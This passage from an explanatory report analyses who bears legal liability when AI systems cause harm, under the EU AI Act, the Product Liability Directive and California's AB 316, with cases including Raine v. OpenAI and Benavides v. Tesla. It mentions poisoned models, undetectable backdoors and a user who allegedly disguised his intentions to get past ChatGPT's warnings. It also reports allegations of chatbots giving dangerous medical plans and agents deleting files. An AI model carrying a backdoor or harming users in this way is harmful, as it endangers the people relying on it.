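Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it so. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the initial compliance assessment and it affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A bank that retrains a purchased credit-scoring model to assess job applicants would probably take on those duties.

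The original provider is then no longer responsible under the Act for that system. Under the amended article, it must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

These rules work better for a company that openly adapts a product than for a saboteur. An intruder who secretly changes a hospital's model won't file compliance documents, so a regulator would still need to ask whether the hospital and the original provider had protected the model properly.

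European Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest treating anyone who modifies a general-purpose model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This threshold is a poor guide to the danger from tampering, because the fine-tuning experiments described earlier planted harmful behaviour with only a few thousand examples, which takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

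### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It explicitly treats software as a product. National governments must write it into their own law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. As corrected in May 2026, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

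The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The travel company's customer in the earlier example, who lost only a deposit, would probably have to sue under another law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and any cybersecurity requirements. According to the directive's introductory recitals, foreseeable use can include misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children.

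Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity weakness. A developer whose poorly protected model was poisoned could therefore owe the victim full compensation, then try to recover some of it from the attacker. But if the victim was partly to blame, a court may reduce or refuse compensation.

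The victim still has to show that the product was defective, and a successful attack doesn't prove this by itself. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates that are within its control. The operator of an online chatbot would therefore be responsible for a dangerous update even if the original version was safe.

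Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer. They can be liable for defects, except those in parts the modification didn't affect. This could cover a company that retrains a downloaded model and sells the result. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a poisoned model free of charge may not be covered.

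Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer might use this defence for a backdoor like those that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable under cryptographic assumptions. The defence would be weak if the developer could have found the tampering in its access logs.

Terms of use can't exclude liability to an injured person, but a developer could still cite that person's breach of the terms as evidence that they were at fault.

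The directive makes a defect easier to prove when the developer holds the evidence. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use.

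When proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly for technical reasons, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. This could help someone harmed by a suspected backdoor, who can't be expected to find a trigger that specialists miss. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other claims. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, attributing at least part of the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" in a filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

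PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI relied partly on its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to support more than 100 times, and that he had disguised his intentions to get past its warnings (The Decoder). If he did disguise them, he made the danger harder to recognise.

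In their complaint, Adam's family use OpenAI's own monitoring records to argue the opposite. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that the company's system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, while ChatGPT mentioned the subject 1,275 times. They call his death a predictable result of design choices. These figures are allegations, but if the system did flag the messages, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the danger was hidden.

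Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to strict product liability only if the defendant proves that it was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause. A distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot hardly seems extraordinary. OpenAI's public admission that safeguards can weaken in long conversations also helps the family, but it came about four months after Adam's death, so they would need earlier records to prove what the company knew before he died.

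Hindustan Times' 2026 list of lawsuits against OpenAI includes no judgment or settlement in the case. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five later private complaints and the separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026.

OpenAI can't argue that an injured person broke its rules if that person never used ChatGPT. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT failed to recognise the threat in the accused gunman's conversations. OpenAI could still argue that the gunman's crime was the real cause of the death. The court would then have to decide what the company could have recognised and prevented.

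### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury has divided fault between a user and the maker of an automated system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and injuring Dillon Angulo.

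In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the compensatory awards against Tesla at $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which together make up Tesla's third of about $129 million in total losses. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

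The directive could divide liability differently. If a European court found a car defective in a similar case, the driver would be a third party, so his fault would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the people he hit. On the Florida jury's figures, Tesla would owe the full $129 million in compensation and could then seek a contribution from the driver. The directive does not provide for the additional $200 million in punitive damages.

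Both sides needed vehicle data to establish what the driver and Autopilot had done before the crash. Tesla had said it did not have a key record from the car. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from a chip in the car, and Tesla later acknowledged having it on its own servers, as The Washington Post reported in August 2025. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. Without the chip, the jury might have had to rely much more on the driver's memory and the company's account.

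The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The victims' side argues that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and, on 9 November 2026, was still asking the federal appeals court to set the verdict aside (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

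The punitive award is also in dispute. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, three state attorneys general want the whole verdict reversed or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation. The punitive damages would then be about $128 million, based on compensation of $42.6 million.

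### The New York Times and provoked copies

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and gave examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. OpenAI said that it had taken tens of thousands of attempts to produce the copies, using misleading prompts that broke its terms of use. The Times said it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

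If OpenAI is right about the number of attempts, the examples are weak evidence of what ordinary readers receive. They may still show that the model had memorised the articles, because a prompt containing an article's first lines doesn't supply the paragraphs that follow. The number of attempts therefore matters less to the Times's claim that OpenAI copied articles to train its models than to its claims that ChatGPT helps users infringe copyright or competes with the newspaper's journalism.

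In April 2025, the judge allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. That November, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026, over OpenAI's objections about relevance and privacy. If one conversation in a million reproduced a Times article, a representative sample of that size would contain about 20. The logs could therefore help either side show how common such copies are. None of these rulings decided the copyright claims themselves.

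### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If a company's AI agent deletes a customer's files, the company can't avoid liability by saying that the agent acted on its own.

Under AB 316, a company can still dispute that its agent caused the loss, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. OpenAI could therefore still plead misuse, as it did in Raine, but it could not defend a claim over the Hugging Face attack by arguing that its agents had acted by themselves.

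### How much a developer should foresee

Developers can fairly argue that they can't foresee every abuse, and carmakers make a similar point about drivers. According to Kang's *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (2026), a trade association told the appeals court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless behaviour. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects to a legal duty to add safety features that aren't standard in the industry.

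A chatbot's developer can see patterns across millions of conversations and change the product for everyone at once, while an injured user can do neither. Plaintiffs' lawyers also argue that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

The parents of Bowen Wan, who died in February 2026 after allegedly following ChatGPT's plan to stop taking her epilepsy medicine, argue that OpenAI knew how to limit medical advice more strictly and chose not to. According to IBTimes UK, they note in their complaint that OpenAI's rules for its models firmly prohibit reproducing copyrighted text but give users more say over medical advice. OpenAI had not yet answered in court. A firm rule might have protected Wan, but it could also deny useful information to patients who ask about their medicines for good reasons.

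Foreseeability also changes with time. A competent developer may not foresee a new method of misuse, but should expect it after users have reported it repeatedly. The Omnibus reflects this by requiring providers of image generators to correct misuse they observe or learn of. When the developer first knew about a problem can therefore matter as much as the user's ingenuity, and the developer's own records are usually the best evidence of this.

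### When the records are missing

Lost records can damage either side's case:

| Missing record | Problem for the injured person | Problem for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | Can't show that an ordinary request led to the harm | Can't show that the user evaded safeguards |
| Model version and system prompt | Can't have an expert replay the conversation | Can't show that the same conversation is normally safe |
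| Training data and access logs | Can't trace a suspected backdoor | Can't show that an outsider planted it despite reasonable precautions |
| Earlier complaints and test results | Can't prove that the developer knew of the danger | Can't prove that it looked for the danger and found none |

Missing evidence usually hurts the injured person first, because they have to prove a case before the developer needs a defence. A saved copy of the conversation helps, but replaying it also requires the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan reportedly died, so her family can't test the model by repeating her questions in the app.

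Under European law, the logs relevant to a claim may be gone before the claimant sues. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, while the Product Liability Directive gives claimants three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The directive presumes a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but doesn't specify whether this covers logs that a company deleted routinely before anyone complained. If it doesn't, the claimant can still argue that proof has become excessively difficult, and the developer would then have to rebut the claim without logs that might have cleared it.

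In American federal courts, a party must generally preserve electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. If it then loses them through carelessness, the judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The judge can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the records were unfavourable or deciding the case outright, only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. State courts have their own rules. In another fatal crash case, a family asked a Florida state court for sanctions that would end the case because Tesla had allegedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests (Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*).
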